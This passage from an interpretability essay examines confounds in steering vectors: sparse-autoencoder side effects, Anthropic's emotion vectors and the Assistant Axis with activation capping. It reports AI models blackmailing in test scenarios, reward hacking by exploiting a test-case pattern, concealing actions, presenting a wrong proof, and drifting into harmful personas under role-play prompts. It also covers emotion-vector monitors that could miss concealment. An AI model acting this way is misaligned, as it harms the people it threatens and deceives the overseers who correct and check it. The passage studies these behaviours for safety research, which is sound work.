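Forecasting also works to some extent for sparse autoencoder features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured how consistently a feature changed the next-token scores across contexts, and how many other features it disturbed for each unit of effect. The predictions used properties available without steering, such as how close a feature's output direction is to those of other features and which features tend to be active with it. Duan then compared new features with clean predictions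 against new features with messy ones:

| Model | Consistency (clean / messy) | Disturbance of other features (clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.5 / 4.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 2B | No clear difference | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear difference | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The screening helped in every model, though only slightly in Gemma, and it helped on both measures only in GPT-2. The most informative property also differed between models, so a rule learned in one may fail in another. All the test contexts came from Wikipedia articles. The disturbance measure counts how many other features change, regardless of what they represent, so a feature that adds exam layout while changing only a few others could still score low on disturbance.

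Researchers could extend Ong and colleagues' method to genre, format and source by training probes on unsteered text to detect exam layout, fiction or forum discussion. They could then use the same formula to predict whether an honesty vector is likely to introduce any of these features. The training examples would need to vary topic and genre separately, or the probes would confuse the two.

Forecasting a vector's effects is a reasonable answer to the pessimist when the goal is to control a model's behavior, as long as direct tests follow. It helps much less when steering is used as evidence, because a correct forecast that a vector will reduce flattery doesn't show whether the vector works by making the model more honest or by making its writing more encyclopedic.

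### Emotions or situations

That difficulty affects a prominent series of experiments by Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt a given emotion. They covered 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They then averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the mean across emotions, which should largely cancel the effects of the genre, author and topics that the stories shared.

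The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions of variation, which together explained half the variance. They projected these directions out of each vector.

The projection can remove whatever varies a lot in neutral text, which probably includes subject and layout. It is unlikely to remove something that usually comes with an emotion. For example, desperate characters tend to have few options left, and neutral transcripts contain few such situations. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain. Their main findings were the same without the correction, and vectors built from dialogues gave similar results, so the findings don't seem to depend on third-person fiction.

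Vocabulary is harder to rule out. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged fixed word vectors, which ignore context, over a similar set of stories that never named the emotion. These averages identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" evidently still contain plenty of other words associated with desperation.

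A test by Sofroniew and colleagues is better evidence that the vectors capture meaning. They varied the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and felt great. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. Word choice can't explain this, because only the dose changed. But the larger dose makes the situation more dangerous and terror more appropriate, so the test doesn't separate an emotion from the circumstances that usually cause it.

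Steering with the vectors changed behaviour too. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into a rating for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also report that emotion vectors changed how often Claude used blackmail in a test scenario. *Gemotions*, an outside replication, tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed someone in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted.

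These changes are in the expected directions, but each rate comes from 100 runs, and chance could easily produce differences from 86% this large. Showing that desperation in particular causes blackmail would also require a comparison with unrelated vectors, such as the one about books on shelves.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be proxies for situations. On this view, the model represents something like "an agent running out of options", and the desperation vector overlaps with that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. The model would have learned this association in pretraining, so extracting the vectors from better stories might not remove it. The stories could also add a confound if most of their desperate characters were trapped.

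According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one reward-hacking task asked Claude to add up lists of numbers within an impossible time limit. Claude noticed a pattern shared by all the test cases and used it as a shortcut. Steering towards desperation made such cheating more common, and steering towards calm made it rarer. Peiris points out that answers steered towards desperation showed no visible distress, while subtracting calm increased capital letters and agitated interruptions as well as cheating, so the same change in behaviour came with very different tones.

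Peiris also draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors increased that model's destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, yet desperation, a negative emotion, rose before reward hacking. Peiris sees a conflict between these results, but negative emotions such as fear and desperation can also have different effects on people. In another episode, the model attempted an impossible proof, and its "satisfied" vector rose as it presented a wrong one. Peiris finds this hard to explain as an emotion, but it seems less puzzling if the model took the proof to be right.

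Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic's report describes these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but gives no emotion readings for them. If features for concealment were active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, a monitor based on those vectors would miss the behaviour. The test would settle this important question about control, but it would not show what the desperation vector represents.

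A crossed set of stories could help separate the effects of emotion and situation. Some characters would be desperate despite having easy choices, and others would be calm despite having no way out. Researchers could compute separate vectors for emotion and situation, then steer with each on the tasks that invite cheating. If only the situation vector increased cheating, making a model sound calmer would be a poor way to make it safer.

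### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents a chatbot's usual persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and bard, and put the same 240 questions to each role. The axis is:

v = (average h when the model answers as itself) − (average h over the roles it fully plays)

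Because the questions are the same, their topics should mostly cancel. The voices of the roles do not.

Steering slightly away from the assistant persona made the models more willing to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but with steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". With extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

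The list of roles may explain this style. It includes an oracle, a leviathan and a hive, so the average role is already more theatrical than the assistant. The three models' agreement is consistent with this explanation, because they all played the same roles. Steering too strongly may also contribute, as it may have with the contemplative voice in the small Qwen model.

Some evidence suggests an association from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer base models. Steering towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer of people with a spiritual purpose. The base models must have learned about these professionals in pretraining. But the vector came from the same role-play, so the spiritual part could reflect the list of roles. Rebuilding the axis with only ordinary occupations,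 such as accountants and mechanics, would show whether the mystical style depends on the more exotic roles.

The axis is related to safety but doesn't measure it directly. Answers further from the assistant end were more often followed by a harmful answer in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, even though the demon gave more harmful answers. Models also moved away from the assistant end when users disclosed emotional problems, pressed them about their own nature or asked for writing in a particular voice. A monitor that treated every such movement as dangerous would flag harmless writing, such as poems.

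To prevent harmful drift, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping. With v scaled to length 1 and τ as a minimum value, they replace h with:

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

If τ is 5 and an activation measures 7 along the axis, capping leaves it unchanged. If the activation measures 2, capping adds 3 units of v. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases, along with any register the vector carries, so capping limits a confound's effect in answers that are already typical of the assistant.

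Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's usual value and capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Their test prompts told the models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and τ using the same kinds of tests, so capping might work somewhat less well on new prompts.

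None of the four benchmarks includes fiction in a distinctive voice, where a register confound should do the most damage. Capping might make even a harmless villain sound like a helpful consultant. Developers could test this by having people rate stories written with and without capping. They could also compare the original axis with one built from harmless and harmful versions of the same roles. If capping along the new axis blocked as many harmful answers and left the stories intact, much of the original axis would be unnecessary for safety.

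### Checks for a claim of trait control

Researchers who claim that steering controls a trait should state which of the two uses their claim supports, because the uses need different checks. Some of these checks build on the steps for finding a provenance confound, and others matter mainly because the trait affects safety.

| Check | For controlling a model | For evidence about a direction |
|---|---|---|
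| Score the behaviour separately from its tone | Essential | Essential |
| Rebuild the vector from another kind of text | Useful | Essential |
| Vary the trait and its usual situation independently | Useful | Essential |
| Compare with several random vectors and unrelated but meaningful ones | Useful | Essential |
| Compare with a prompt that asks for the trait | Essential | Not needed |
| Measure refusals and other safety behaviours at the strength in use | Essential | Useful |
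| Test the kinds of conversation in which people will use the model | Essential | Useful |

Evaluations of honesty and reward hacking should score tone separately, because a judge can mistake it for the trait. For honesty, the grader should compare the model's statements with information the model is known to have. For reward hacking, the grader should check whether the program solves the general problem, regardless of how calm the model sounds while writing it.

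A comparison between a steering vector and a prompt should include side effects. A vector that doubles the effect of a prompt but also makes the model answer harmful requests more often is hardly an improvement. Developers can use forecasts to decide where to look for side effects, but they should measure refusals whatever the forecast or the cosine similarity. They should also test at the strength they plan to deploy, since an effect can change direction as strength increases.

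A developer can pass the checks for control without knowing what the vector represents. Capping, for example, could be worth using even if the Assistant Axis turned out to be partly a direction for plain prose. Researchers should then claim only that capping reduces harmful answers in the conversations tested. To claim that it works by strengthening the assistant's character, they would also have to show that plain prose alone doesn't have the same effect.
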